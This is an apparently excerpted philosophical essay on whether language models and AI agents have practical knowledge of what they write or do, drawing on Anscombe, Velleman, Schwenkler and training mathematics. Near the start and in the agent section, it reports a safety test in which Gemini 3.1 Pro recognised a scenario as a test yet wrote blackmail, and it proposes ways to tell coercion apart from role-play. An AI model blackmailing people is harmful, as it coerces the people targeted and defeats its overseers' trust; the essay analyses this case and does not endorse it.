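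The post cites tests by Google DeepMind in which the model Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised that a situation was artificial and behaved unethically anyway. In one case, Gemini described the scenario as a safety test containing blackmail material and commented that blackmail "perfectly fits the scenario". The author infers that Gemini was continuing the story in the most coherent way, not pursuing an outcome it preferred. This reading of the remark is plausible, but a model that had learned to play along with puzzles could behave the same way, and a model's comment on its behaviour may not reveal what caused it.

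A language model's prediction of "butter" makes the model more likely to output "butter". At temperature 1, the model outputs "butter" with exactly the predicted probability.

### Why a perfect match is no evidence

This exactness can look like remarkable self-knowledge. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as her probabilities imply. For example, it rains on 30% of the days to which she gives a 30% chance of rain. Weather forecasters need a great deal of data to become calibrated, but a language model is calibrated about its own next token without any. The argument for this needs only the sampling rule, and it does not appear in Velleman, Newstead or the LessWrong post.

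Take all the occasions on which a network gives some token a probability of 0.3. At temperature 1, the program has a chance of exactly 0.3 of drawing that token on each occasion, so in the long run it draws the token on 30% of them. The same goes for any other probability r:

P(the next token is x, given that the network gives x probability r) = r

The weights matter here only because they produce the distribution. They could come from months of training or be random numbers in an untrained network. The untrained network would produce gibberish, and its probabilities would match the gibberish perfectly.

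Calibration about other people's writing is closer to speculative knowledge, because the texts came first and determine what is right. If a network gives "butter" a probability of 0.665 in sentences that people have already written, and "butter" comes next in about two thirds of them, the network has learned something about those texts. An untrained network would fail this test.

Changing the temperature removes the match without changing the network. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of drawing a token is proportional to the square of its original probability. The table compares three networks on the sentence about the shop. The "network's probability" is the probability its logits give at temperature 1.

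| Network | Logits for butter, margarine, jam | Network's probability for "butter" | Frequency of "butter" at temperature 1 | Frequency of "butter" at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 2, 1, 0 | 0.665 | 0.665 | 0.867 |
| Untrained | 0.2, 0.5, −0.1 | 0.324 | 0.324 | 0.297 |
| Indifferent | 0, 0, 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

At temperature 0.5, a network's probabilities still match its own output only if it gives every token the same probability. Let pᵢ be the network's probability for token i, and let S be the sum of the squares of all these probabilities. The program draws token i with probability pᵢ²/S. A softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so pᵢ²/S equals pᵢ only if pᵢ equals S. S is the same for every token, so every token must have the same probability.

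If we define the model's prediction as the distribution the program samples from, after the temperature setting, then the prediction was 0.867. That restores the match, but only by definition. It also makes the prediction partly the work of whoever set the temperature.

A better defence is that we should expect practical knowledge to come with a guaranteed match. Velleman's diner will be right whatever she expects to eat, and nobody concludes that she doesn't know what she is having. This is true, so the calibration argument does not refute the claim that the distribution is knowledge. But the match isn't evidence for the claim either. Evidence for a claim has to be more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, and at temperature 1 a network's distribution matches its output whether or not it knows what it is writing.

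Some predictions influence events less directly. *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, studies cases such as a bank that predicts which borrowers will default. If the bank charges those borrowers more interest, its prediction makes them more likely to default. In the paper's terms, a predictive model is performatively stable if it is the best predictor of the data that result from its own use. Such a model is a fixed point of retraining, because retraining it on those data would leave it unchanged.

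Suppose that when the bank predicts a default rate of p, the actual rate is 0.1 + 0.5p. A prediction of 0.1 leads to a rate of 0.15, and a new prediction of 0.15 leads to 0.175. If the bank keeps updating, it approaches 0.2, the only prediction that comes out exactly right. The bank can reach 0.2 only by learning how borrowers respond or by luck, so a bank that has settled on 0.2 has probably learned how they respond.

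For a language model at temperature 1, the actual frequency equals the predicted probability, p. Every distribution is therefore a fixed point, so no prediction can be wrong and there is nothing to find out. The diner has fewer fixed points, one for each dish she could choose. Her epistemic freedom is having more than one, and her desire for soup determines which she reaches.

Rewarding a model for predicting its own text would not help either. A common measure of prediction error is surprise, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that came up. The trained network in the table has an average surprise of about 0.83 at its own output, and the indifferent one about 1.10. A network that gave "jam" a probability of 0.99 and split the rest between the other two would do much better, averaging about 0.06, because it would write "jam" almost every time, whatever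 the man bought. A system that only had to predict itself could thus succeed by becoming repetitive. The system described in the LessWrong post would need its built-in biases, or training on other people's texts, to prevent this.

### The leaves and the loaded die

A self-fulfilling prediction may need more than agreement with the output to be practical knowledge. Anscombe discusses Wittgenstein's talking leaves, which announce their own movements, while considering the idea that an expression of intention is a special kind of prediction. She finds the analogy unsatisfactory because the announcements seem to be no more than an "unnecessary accompaniment" to the movements. If the leaves would have moved in the same way without their thoughts, they are nothing like people who act on their intentions. Schwenkler takes this to show that, on any account of practical knowledge, it must not be a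 lucky accident that an agent's movements agree with her thoughts about them.

A loaded die has the opposite defect. Suppose someone hides a weight in a die so that it lands on six half the time. The weight helps cause the sixes, since there would be fewer without it. We could write down a distribution that describes the loading, and the results over many throws would match it. But the die has no thought of a six, and nobody would say it knows how it will land.

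Unlike the leaves, a language model's distribution has causal influence on the outcome, since adding 2 to the logit of "margarine" can change the word. But the die also has causal influence and is calibrated, so these two properties don't distinguish the model's distribution from the die.

Unlike the die, which contains only a lump of metal, the network has internal states that carry a great deal of information. Motor commands in the human brain show why this may not be enough. When someone raises her arm, cells in her brain send signals through the spinal cord to her muscles. These signals help to cause the movement, and they carry information about it because they differ from one movement to another. Many neuroscientists think the brain also uses a copy of the command to predict how the movement will feel. This prediction would be available early, whereas feedback from the muscles typically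 takes 20–50 milliseconds to reach the brain, according to Newstead.

Yet the person has no practical knowledge of the muscle contractions that her nervous system specifies, predicts and produces. She knows that she is raising her arm, or perhaps that she is voting. Newstead doubts that a mechanism for monitoring movements could explain how people know what they are doing under such broad descriptions. A forward pass might likewise specify the next token in detail without there being any knowledge of what the text is doing.

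Even a real thought that causes what it is about can cause it in the wrong way. Donald Davidson described a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would free him of both. The thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen and the other man falls. His desire and belief cause the very movement that would satisfy his desire, but he does not let go intentionally.

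The climber example also counts against treating a self-fulfilling belief as practical knowledge. If the climber thinks "I am going to let go", and the thought makes him tremble and lose his grip, his prediction has made itself true, but he has not let go on purpose. The same would hold even if the thought made him lose his grip every time.

Davidson doubted that anyone could say in general what the right way is. Schwenkler answers that an agent's thinking has to guide or control her movements. The climber's thought sets off his trembling but does not guide his grip. In a language model, the softmax and the draw that lead from a distribution to its token work as engineers designed them to, and nothing like the climber's panic intervenes. But the network can't guide a single draw either, because once the program has picked a random number, nothing in the network can change the result. If a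 language model guides anything, it does so over several tokens, when later forward passes respond to what the program has already written.

### What a self-model would have to do

Defenders of the efficient-cause reading can accept most of this. The definitions in the LessWrong post apply to a predictor with a self-model, which includes beliefs about what the predictor itself believes and does. A die has no such beliefs, so the definitions don't make every self-fulfilling process an agent.

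*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* gives a reason to expect self-models in language models. A chess player who has left a piece undefended may move quickly and look unconcerned, because a long pause would warn her opponent. This requires her to think about how her opponent sees her, and so about herself. Training a model to satisfy users might create a similar pressure, since a model does better if it can anticipate what users expect of it. This makes it plausible that a self-model would be useful, but it does not show that any particular model has one, or that the self-model causes what the model writes.

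To answer the calibration argument, the self-model has to be more than the output distribution, which would match the output anyway. It would have to contain something like "I am going to answer in French", not just information about how texts of this sort usually continue. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) test whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict the first model's behaviour. If the second model does just as well, the first may have no special access to itself. It would then know its own behaviour only from the record, as the detective knows what the shopper buys. Binder and colleagues also report that when they changed a model's behaviour, its predictions about itself changed accordingly.

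Asking a model directly would be much less informative. Ackerman (2026), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, points out that models can produce convincing descriptions of an inner life just from having learned from huge amounts of human writing. He therefore looks for methods that do not rely on what a model says about itself, and draws on research on animals.

Good self-prediction would still not be enough, because Wittgenstein's leaves might predict themselves perfectly. To escape the comparison, a defender would have to show that the self-model helps to produce the behaviour it represents. Researchers could look for a state that represents the model's answering in French, replace it with one for German and leave everything else unchanged. If the model then answered in German, the state would affect which language the model uses. Anthropic's researchers made a similar swap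 with "spider" and "ant", but those states represented an animal in a question and not the model's own answer.

The change would also have to come about in the right way. If the replacement only disrupted the computation and the model happened to produce German, the model would resemble the climber. If the same replacement led to fluent German on many subjects, and the model went back to German after someone had inserted a French phrase, that would be evidence of guidance, which the die and the climber both lack.

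Even then, the insomniac would still be a counterexample. A model might, for example, make two mistakes in a calculation and then represent itself as a system that gets calculations wrong. If this self-model caused it to make a third mistake, the very one it predicted, the self-model would be accurate and would have caused what it represented. But it would no more be an intention than the insomniac's belief that he will not sleep. A defender would need to find a difference in the model between predicting something because it is aiming at it and merely expecting to do it. Velleman draws this distinction using desire, while Anscombe draws it by asking which things the agent is doing in order to do others.

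## Does the computation give the output the form of an action?

On the rival reading of Anscombe's phrase, practical knowledge is a formal cause, which means it makes an action the action it is. Vashti, Schwenkler's cook, is making a soufflé, not just moving her hand, because she understands the movement as a step towards the soufflé. A language model would have practical knowledge in this sense if something in its computation made its output a particular action, such as recommending butter, rather than some other action.

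### What is left without the knowledge

Schwenkler explains the idea by adapting a question from Wittgenstein, who asked what is left when we subtract the fact that my arm goes up from the fact that I raise my arm. Schwenkler asks what is left when we subtract a person's knowledge of what she is doing from the fact that she is doing something intentionally. In Vashti's case, a moving hand and a broken egg are left, and these could equally be part of making an omelette.

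Schwenkler also compares asking what a bag of apples weighs with asking what a sentence on a blackboard says. There could have been bags of apples even if nobody had ever thought about weight, but without a meaning there would be no sentence to ask about. Anscombe thinks that "Why are you doing that?" resembles the question about the sentence. That question is about something that is one event only because the agent's thinking orders its parts as means and ends.

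Vashti didn't have to think this through before she reached for the egg. Philosophers since Aristotle have written out practical reasoning as a syllogism that leads from a goal to an action. For Anscombe, the syllogism describes an order that the action has whether or not the agent reasoned through it, and the agent's answers to a series of "Why?" questions show the same order less formally. Newstead considers the objection that this is still too intellectual, since people often act without deliberating. She replies that practical reasoning need not consist of sentences. Someone can work out how to get a table through a door by imagining it tilted different ways. So a model that writes no plan before it answers could still, in principle, meet the condition.

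Newstead uses an argument popularly attributed to Harry Truman to show how reasoning can change what someone does. In the argument, Truman wants to end the war quickly with an American victory, thinks that only devastating force will make Japan surrender, and concludes that he will drop the atomic bomb. If he had not thought that the bomb would end the war quickly, dropping it would not have been intentional under the description "acting so as to end the war quickly". Newstead adds that Anscombe did not see Truman's action in this way.

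### How much the agent knows

Newstead compares action with regret, which a person feels only if she understands her feeling as being sorry for something she has done. But regret is a state of mind, whereas dropping a bomb changes the world, and describing an act does not make it happen. Newstead therefore claims only that practical knowledge determines what someone does by supplying the descriptions under which it is intentional. Whether the person succeeds also depends on the world.

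Newstead builds on the philosopher Richard Moran, who wrote that an agent's own conception of what he is doing "has some claim to determine what the action itself is". Özaltun objects that Moran weakens Anscombe's thesis by limiting what an agent knows without observation to the description under which her action is intentional. Anscombe gives the example of a director who is supposed to know what happens at a building site without ever seeing it. Özaltun points out that Moran's essay on practical knowledge never mentions this example.

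On Moran's view, a language model's computation would only have to supply a description such as "recommending butter". On Özaltun's view, it would also have to amount to knowledge of what appears in the text, although a random draw helps determine what appears.

Kieran Setiya (2016), in another essay called *Anscombe on Practical Knowledge*, limits the formal-cause reading differently. He reads Anscombe as holding that an agent's practical knowledge causes its object in some cases but not all. It is a formal cause when its object is "formally the description of an executed intention", but people also have practical knowledge of their future and past actions. For example, a woman who has decided to bake tomorrow might know that she will bake, although there is no baking yet for her knowledge to organise. An output distribution always comes before its token, so if it were practical knowledge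 of the token, it would be knowledge of something still to come. We are therefore more likely to find a formal cause in writing already under way.

### Two gardeners at the pump

Schwenkler accepts that practical knowledge is a formal cause but thinks it must also influence the movements themselves. If it only supplied a description of them, it could be as idle as the thoughts of Wittgenstein's wind-blown leaves. In his later chapter *Practical Knowledge*, he holds that Anscombe meant practical knowledge to be both the formal and the efficient cause of its object. Vashti's knowledge would then make her movement an egg-cracking and also help guide her hand.

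In *Deviant Formal Causation*, Paul (2011) argues that the formal-cause reading counts too much as intentional. She adapts Anscombe's example of a man who pumps poisoned water into the cistern of a house. Paul's version has two gardeners who move in exactly the same way and both know that the people in the house will drink the poison. One wants to kill them because they are a gang of evil politicians, while the other only wants to earn his pay.

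Each gardener knows, without watching himself, that he is poisoning the people in the house. If this knowledge fixed the form of the action, both men would be poisoning them intentionally. But for the gardener who wants his pay, the poisoning seems to be a foreseen side effect. Paul calls this problem deviant formal causation, after the problem of deviant causal chains. In a deviant causal chain, an intention causes the intended result by accident, as when the climber's nerves loosen his grip.

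A natural reply is that the gardeners reason differently. One reasons from wanting the politicians dead to working the pump, while the other reasons from wanting his pay and realises separately that he will poison people. Paul answers that both men knew about the poison when they decided what to do. If asked why he was poisoning the household, the second gardener could truthfully say that he had to fill the cistern to earn his pay and that this was the only water. Calling the poisoning one man's aim and the other's byproduct only restates the difference that the theory has to explain. Paul thinks that theories on which intentions are efficient causes handle this difference better.

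Schwenkler replies that two people can both represent a poisoning while the representation plays a different role in what each does. Anscombe suggests finding out which role it plays by telling the man at the pump that the poison is old and won't work. If he is trying to kill the household, he will probably be frustrated or look for better poison. If he only wants his pay, he can carry on pumping. Anscombe admits that this test is imperfect, because the man might hide his reaction or give up his plan.

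This is a good answer to Paul, because it explains what having an aim involves without assuming that one gardener has it. But it makes the formal-cause reading depend partly on efficient causes. The first man's pumping is a poisoning because he is ready to change what he does if the poisoning is about to fail. The gardener who wants his pay has the same knowledge without that readiness. A language model could likewise represent what its output will do without aiming at it.

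### A recommendation in one forward pass

Suppose a user asks a model what to fry an egg in, and the model has written "I would use". The next forward pass makes "butter" the most probable word, ahead of "margarine" and "jam". If the program draws "butter", the model appears to have recommended butter.

But the model might compute exactly the same probabilities while writing a line for a character in a story or giving an example of bad advice. In the story, the character recommends butter, but the model, if it does anything, is writing dialogue. In the example of bad advice, nobody recommends butter. Since the probabilities are the same in all these cases, they cannot be what makes one of them a recommendation, just as the movements of Vashti's hand do not determine whether she is making a soufflé or an omelette.

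The surrounding conversation does distinguish them. "I would use butter" reads as a recommendation in English when it answers the user's question. But the subtraction test shows that this form comes from the language and the situation. If we take away the model's whole computation and have someone else type the same words into its reply, the user still reads them as a recommendation.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that a shared language cannot always settle what someone means. Mandelkern and Linzen think that a speaker may need only a general intention to be part of a linguistic community. The paper replies that this intention may determine which language the speaker is using, but that resolving an ambiguity often takes a more specific intention. For example, if a user has a low-fat spread and an unusually pale butter in the fridge, and the model writes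 "use the light one", English does not settle which it means.

The paper also says that these intentions can be implicit, so a speaker might be unable to put them into words. This is a sensible standard for language models too. A model would not have to be able to report its intention, but something in it would have to settle which tub "the light one" refers to. Still, the paper's conclusion follows only if models have no such intentions, and some people think they do.

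The internal states are a better candidate than the distribution, because they can differ when the distributions are the same. One state might reflect that a user has asked for advice, and another that a character in a story is speaking. But a state that is active whenever a text contains advice would also be active while the model reads a cookery column. To carry the description "recommending butter" in the relevant sense, the state would have to concern what the model itself is writing.

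The forward pass would also have to order the word as a means to the recommendation, favouring "butter" because writing "butter" is a way of recommending it. Vashti's action has this kind of order, since she moves her hand because doing so is a way of cracking the egg. In Anthropic's experiment with the question about the animal that spins webs, a state for "spider" led to the answer "8" through a different kind of connection. Spiders have eight legs, which is a reason to think the answer is 8.

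Researchers could test for such an order by changing only a state that represents the model's aim, not its information about eggs and fats. If they changed the aim from recommending a fat to naming one to avoid, the next word should change too, perhaps to "margarine" for a model that rates margarine badly. They could also run a check based on Paul's gardeners. The same pass might represent that the answer will be short and that it will please a butter manufacturer. If researchers made butter a bad choice for the user, a model that aimed to give good advice should name something else, even if that would please the manufacturer less.

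A single pass is long enough to carry the description of an action. Even in the moment it takes Vashti to move her hand an inch, she knows that she is making a soufflé. Similarly, a pass that contributes one word could carry a description of the whole reply. But it cannot respond to what happens next. If the draw produces "jam", only a later pass can respond to it. So if practical knowledge has to guide an action as well as give it a form, we have to look at more than one pass.

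### From one pass to a whole run

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model writes an instruction, such as a search on a shop's website. The program carries it out and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. Suppose a user asks an agent to order butter for a cake. The agent writes a plan to search for butter, put it in the basket and pay. It adds a product, but the basket page shows that it is a baking spread. The agent removes it and searches again.

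The run seems to have the order that Anscombe's "Why?" questions bring out. The agent opened the shop's website to find butter, and it was looking for butter because the user wanted to bake a cake. But the written plan does not prove that this order governs what the agent does. Vashti might explain to her daughter how to make a soufflé just to show that it is too much work this morning, and then get her a bowl of cereal. Her explanation would give the right steps, but it wouldn't guide what she did. A model's plan could also fail to guide the agent's actions, if the agent would have taken the same steps without it.

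We can check this with Schwenkler's example of a shopper who puts the margarine back when he realises what he has picked up. We keep the user's request the same, except in the last row of the table, where it lapses. We then change what the agent takes itself to be doing and see whether its next step changes in a way that serves the request.

| What the agent reads | If "ordering butter for the cake" guides the run | If the description is idle |
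|---|---|---|
| The basket contains butter | It pays | It pays |
| The basket contains baking spread | It removes the spread and looks for butter | It pays |
| The shop has no butter | It looks for another fat that suits a cake, or asks the user | It pays for whatever is in the basket |
| The user has cancelled the cake | It stops | It pays |

The second row alone would not show much, because a thermostat also responds when the temperature is wrong, without representing what the heating is for. The last two rows are a harder test because the right step depends on why the user wanted butter. If she had wanted it for a photograph of a butter dish, another fat might be no use, and cancelling the cake would make no difference. An agent that handled the same shortage differently depending on the purpose would be doing more than keeping to a fixed target. A programmer could write a separate rule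 for each of these cases, so the evidence would be stronger if the agent also responded well in cases nobody had prepared it for.

Some models write out intermediate steps or generate several answers and select one. Keshet (2026) would deny that even this amounts to acting for reasons. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, a paper about moral responsibility, Keshet argues that the steps still come from learned statistical patterns, and that the selection typically depends on likelihood, consistency or an external score. The system may pick the most frequent answer without understanding the alternatives as competing reasons.

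Keshet is right that picking the most frequent of several answers is not deliberation, and that a random draw is not a choice. But a process that follows statistical patterns may still have a means-end order. A neurologist could describe every nerve signal in Vashti's arm without mentioning a soufflé. Anscombe would expect this, because on her view the order of an action does not appear in a description of its material parts.

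Keshet also needs to show that nothing in a model both represents its outputs as its own and guides them. He says that producing an output involves no "self-reference or ownership", partly because models learn to predict human text and do not sample during training. This is true of the first stage of training, but developers now commonly follow it with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates text and training reinforces whatever earned a high reward. So we can't rule out that models represent their outputs as their own by describing them as predictors of other people's writing, though reinforcement learning doesn't show that they do.

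It can be hard to tell which description guides an agent. For example, in a safety test discussed in the LessWrong post on self-prediction, Gemini 3.1 Pro remarked that blackmail "perfectly fits the scenario". A model that has recognised a test as artificial could write the same threat whether it was trying to force someone to do something or playing out a scenario, as an actor does when he threatens another character on stage.

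Anscombe's question about the old poison suggests a way to tell whether the model was trying to get its way or writing a fitting story. The testers could change the scenario so that the blackmail cannot work, for instance by having the victim reveal his secret first. A model that was trying to get its way should then look for some other form of pressure. It might send the threat anyway if it was writing a story, since failed blackmail can make just as good a story. The testers could also try to convince the model that the situation was real. If it then stopped threatening people, its belief that it was being tested had been guiding what it did.

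Gemini's remark is some evidence that it was playing out a scenario, because it gives the fit with the scenario as a reason. But people can be wrong about their own reasons. Newstead discusses a study by Nisbett and Wilson in which people said they preferred a product for its quality, although it was no better than the others and its position had mostly shaped their choice. She replies that people can make such mistakes and still know what they are doing in ordinary cases, such as brushing their teeth. Her reply is reasonable for people because their everyday explanations usually match what they go on to do, but one would have to check separately whether a model's explanations do too.

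If an agent passes all these tests, the best candidate for its practical knowledge is the series of forward passes, provided that successive passes use the same description to select the output. But then each pass seems to get its information about what the agent is doing from the text. The agent's written plan is still not practical knowledge, any more than a shopping list is, and the random draws do not contain that knowledge either.

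### Learning what one is doing from one's own text

When the agent is about to pay, the forward pass depends on what the agent wrote and read earlier. Attention also gives it access to earlier internal states, but with fixed weights the text determines these too. So if the model knows that it is ordering butter, it seems to have found out by reading, as anyone else could. Anscombe would regard this as a serious objection. In a passage that Paul quotes, she says that someone who answers "I knew I was doing that, but only because I observed it" has rejected the question "Why?", so the action would not be intentional under that description.

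Human agents also depend on perception. Davidson's carbon copier may be making his copies intentionally without knowing that he is. He has to look through the pile to find out whether the writing has reached the bottom.

Michael Thompson, a philosopher who defends Anscombe's view, replies with a more ordinary case. A man who wants ten copies writes on the top sheet and then looks to see how many have come out. If some have not, he removes the good ones and starts again. Thompson says that even if this takes five rounds, the man is making ten copies from the first faint impression onwards and knows it throughout. He looks to find out how far he has got. An agent might similarly know that it is ordering butter and read the basket page only to see whether it has succeeded.

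Schwenkler thinks that perception sometimes does more than this. In his example, the man at the pump has heard that the pipe often breaks, but he has a device that shows how much poison is in the house's water supply. He knows that he is replenishing the supply if the level rises, and has evidence that he isn't if it stays the same. He relies on the device to know what he is doing now, but his knowledge is still practical, because he uses it to keep his action on course.

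Anscombe would say that the man knows practically what he is doing and knows speculatively, through his senses, what is happening to the water. Schwenkler answers that the two kinds of knowledge cannot always be separated, since the man can know that he is filling the cistern only if he knows that water is getting through the pipe. This seems right. Without the device, he would still know what he was trying to do, but he would have little reason to think he was doing it.

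Other writers also allow for perception in an agent's knowledge. *Practical Knowledge as Knowledge of a Normative Judgment* defends the view that an action can itself be a normative judgment. It argues against the objection that people's knowledge of their actions includes perceptual knowledge and knowledge of what they have already done, while knowledge of a normative judgment includes neither. An agent halfway through an order needs both kinds of knowledge, because it has to see what is in the basket and know whether it has already paid.

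Kevin Falvey, another philosopher of action, compares the role of perception in action to its role in working through a mathematical proof on paper. Someone doing the proof has to see the lines, but none of her premises are about the marks on the page. She uses her eyes to keep track of her own reasoning. A model might likewise use its written plan as a kind of memory, and use the basket page as the man at the pump uses his device.

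A harder version of the objection concerns the aim itself. Schwenkler agrees that someone who knew what she was doing only by perceiving herself do it would lack an agent's knowledge. The man at the pump is better off, because he knows what he means to do before he looks at the device. A forward pass has no aim before it processes the text, which contains both the request to order butter and the plan.

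One reply uses Anscombe's shopping list, which directs the shopper in the same way even if his wife wrote it. Suppose he has forgotten everything about the list and finds it in his pocket outside the shop. He reads "butter" and goes in to buy some. His aim came from a piece of paper, but once he has adopted it, he buys the butter intentionally. A reader can therefore get an aim from a text and still have practical knowledge, provided he then acts on that aim.

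But a detective could find the same list and use it to predict what the shopper will buy. A model can also use a text this way. If a user shows it the record of another agent's run and asks what that agent will do next, the model may write the same step it would have written if it had been given the order itself. Brian O'Shaughnessy, a philosopher of action whom Schwenkler discusses, describes an observer as an "attendant questioner" of something that takes its own course. As long as nothing goes wrong, we can't tell from the next step alone whether the model is carrying out the order or predicting what another agent will do.

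The difference would appear if the other agent were careless and had baking spread in its basket. A model predicting this agent well would write that it goes on to pay, whereas a model ordering butter would take the spread out of the basket.

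## When the distribution and the text disagree, which is mistaken?

Anscombe's two lists also differ only once something goes wrong, when the shopper has to correct his basket and the detective his list.

An output distribution can also disagree with a text. Suppose a network gives "butter" a probability of 0.665, "margarine" 0.245 and "jam" 0.090, and the next word in the text is "margarine". How the word got there determines whether this is a mistake and, if so, whether the mistake is in the distribution or the text.

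### The text came first

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a network predicts texts that people have already written. Suppose one of them contains the sentence "He went to the shop and bought some margarine". The program measures the network's error on a word, called the loss, as the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave that word. Here the network gave "margarine" a probability of 0.245, so the loss is −ln 0.245, or about 1.41. With a probability of 0.9, the loss would have been about 0.11.

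The program then works out how the loss would change if each logit rose slightly. These rates of change make up the gradient. For logit uᵢ and loss L, the rate is

∂L/∂uᵢ = pᵢ − yᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of token i, and yᵢ is 1 for the token in the text and 0 for all the others. For butter, margarine and jam, the gradient is (0.665, −0.755, 0.090). The negative number means that a higher logit for "margarine" would reduce the loss.

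Training moves against the gradient. If the program could subtract the gradient from the logits directly, the logits would go from 2, 1 and 0 to 1.335, 1.755 and −0.090, and the probability of "margarine" would rise from 0.245 to 0.551. In practice, the program makes small changes to the weights that push the logits in this direction.

Pretraining changes the distribution to fit the text, so the distribution is like the detective's record. But the detective writes down one word, which is either right or wrong, whereas a single occurrence of "margarine" doesn't make a probability of 0.245 wrong. If writers continue the sentence with "margarine" in a proportion q of cases, the average gradient on its logit is 0.245 − q. When q is also 0.245, the gradients from different texts cancel out. Pretraining therefore corrects mismatches between the distribution and how often people write each word,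 and a single sentence is only weak evidence of a mismatch.

### The program draws an unlikely word

Now suppose the model is writing the sentence itself and a draw of 0.70 selects "margarine". The surprise is again 1.41, but in ordinary generation the program calculates no loss and doesn't change the weights. It keeps the word and continues from there.

If the distribution were an intention to write "butter", writing "margarine" would be a slip. Anscombe gives the example of someone who says "Now I press Button A" and presses Button B. Frost (2012), in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, explains that she need not have a false belief about the buttons. Her thumb may just have landed in the wrong place. No false belief explains "margarine" either, but the person failed to do what she said she was doing, while the program did what its designers meant it to do, which was to pick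 "margarine" about a quarter of the time.

One could still compare the distribution to a decision to leave the choice to chance. A shopper who rolls a die to decide between butter and margarine makes no mistake in buying margarine if the roll comes up margarine. On this view, a mistake is possible only over many draws. If a fault in the sampling program made "jam" come up half the time, contrary to the distribution, engineers would fix the program to match the distribution, and so would be using the distribution as a standard for the output.

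This likeness to the shopper's list is real, but it does not make the distribution knowledge. A document sent to a printer is also a standard for the printed page, and nobody thinks the document is knowledge of what the printer is doing. Engineers can also set aside the distribution as a standard when they like. In nucleus sampling, a common method, the program keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a chosen total, such as 0.9, and discards the rest. This removes "jam" and raises the probability of "butter" to 0.731 and "margarine" to 0.269.

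It may also be too early to look for a slip after one word. The sentence could continue "margarine, but his wife sent him back for butter". Frost points out that a person who is still doing something need not have made a mistake yet. The shopper with margarine in his basket can still put it back before he pays.

### A reward judges the word

Suppose that during reinforcement learning the model draws "margarine" and receives a penalty of 1, so that the reward R is −1. The simplest policy-gradient method, which makes rewarded outputs more likely and penalised ones less likely, changes each logit in proportion to

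R(yᵢ − pᵢ)

where yᵢ is now 1 for the token that the program drew. The changes are (0.665, −0.755, 0.090). Adding them to the logits gives 2.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The probability of "margarine" falls to 0.076, and that of "butter" rises to 0.858.

These are the same three numbers as in pretraining, but the program now adds them instead of subtracting. With a reward of +1, the step would be identical to a pretraining step on a text containing "margarine". So we can't tell from the arithmetic alone whether the distribution is like the detective's record. We also have to know where the word came from and what made it right or wrong.

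Here the output is at fault, as it is when the shopper buys the wrong thing, but not because it disagrees with the distribution. If the program had drawn "butter" and received the same penalty, the changes would have been (−0.335, 0.245, 0.090), making "butter" less likely even though the network had given it the highest probability. Similarly, suppose a man writes "margarine" on his list, buys margarine and then learns that his wife wanted butter. His shopping agrees with his list but not with what his wife wanted, so he writes a different list next time.

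As Wagner and Abend explain, a model that only maximised reward would put all its probability on the best-rewarded response, so developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the pretrained distribution. With the usual penalty, the ideal tuned distribution is found by multiplying each pretrained probability by exp(r/β) and rescaling, where r is the response's reward and β is the penalty's weight. If "butter" has a reward of 1 and the other words have a reward of 0, its probability becomes 0.844 when β is 1 and 0.991 when β is 0.25. The tuned distribution must therefore fit both the reward and, indirectly, the texts that people wrote.

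Many models also learn from examples of helpful answers in supervised fine-tuning. The loss is the same as in pretraining, so the examples determine what is right. An apprentice who copies his master's joints also corrects his idea of a joint to match them, but he does so in order to make joints himself.

### Three standards for a probability

The butter example has so far assumed that a pretrained probability should match what people write. But a probability can also be meant to match events or to give the best answer, and each aim has its own standard of error. The biased coin that Wagner and Abend discuss illustrates this. The table assumes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time and that writers mention heads in 75% of their reports.

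| Intended distribution | What it should express | Right probability for "heads" |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | How people continue such a text | 0.75 |
| Event | How often the coin lands heads | 0.60 |
| Response | The best answer to "What will it land on?" | 1 |

A probability of 1 would be a very bad estimate of the coin's behaviour. But someone who has to call the toss does best by always saying "heads", since calling tails 40% of the time would lower the score.

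Researchers can easily confuse these standards. Wagner and Abend discuss a comparison of two prompts. One is the beginning of a sentence, "The keys to the cabinet", and the other is a question about which word is most likely to come next. The probability of "are" after the first prompt should match how often people write it there. After the second, it should be close to 1 if "are" is the most common continuation. We should therefore expect a gap between the two probabilities and not treat it as a defect in the model.

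The response distribution comes closest to a decision. Wagner and Abend compare a model that states someone's date of birth without qualification with one that gives the same date but adds that it isn't sure. If that date is the best guess, both should always give it. Any doubt should appear in the wording of the answer rather than lower the probability of giving it. Similarly, a shopper who is only 60% sure that the shop has butter can have fully decided to ask for some.

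But a distribution can put all its probability on one answer without being a decision. This happens in any program that always picks the highest-scoring option. And if people nearly always answer a question the same way, a pretrained network will too, just because it has learned what they say.

### Do tuned models plan what they write?

In *Predicting vs. Acting*, an early study of how tuning affects prediction, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared pretrained models, mainly versions of Llama 2 and OLMo, with versions tuned to produce answers people prefer. The tuned versions were worse at predicting text in all nine collections tested, including those made up of conversations with chat assistants. More training on the same kinds of text did not close the gap.

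The tuned models were much more certain about their own writing than the pretrained models were about theirs, giving the most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7. On text by people, the tuned models were slightly less certain than the pretrained ones.

Li and colleagues also collected 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. A tuned model's answers to the same prompt often shared long passages ("anchor spans") in the same order, with different text between them. On average, the most common run of ten words or word-pieces appeared in 60% of a tuned model's answers to a prompt. Li and colleagues suggest that these passages work as a blueprint. In their view, an agent has to make its future behaviour predictable to itself, while a good predictor of other people's texts has to preserve all the uncertainty in them.

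The idea resembles Velleman's view that people make themselves intelligible by doing what they expect to do. But high certainty about one's own output is weak evidence of a plan, because a network that wrote "jam" almost every time would also be highly certain. Li and colleagues partly answer this objection by adjusting the sampling so that the tuned and pretrained models used about equally varied phrases. The tuned model was still more certain. They also found that a tuned model's internal states carried more information about the next few tokens it would write. But a state that lets researchers predict a passage doesn't necessarily produce it, and the shared passages could be habits of phrasing. Wagner and Abend offer another explanation, which is that a prompt phrased as a question may call for one confident answer, in which case the narrower distribution fits the situation.

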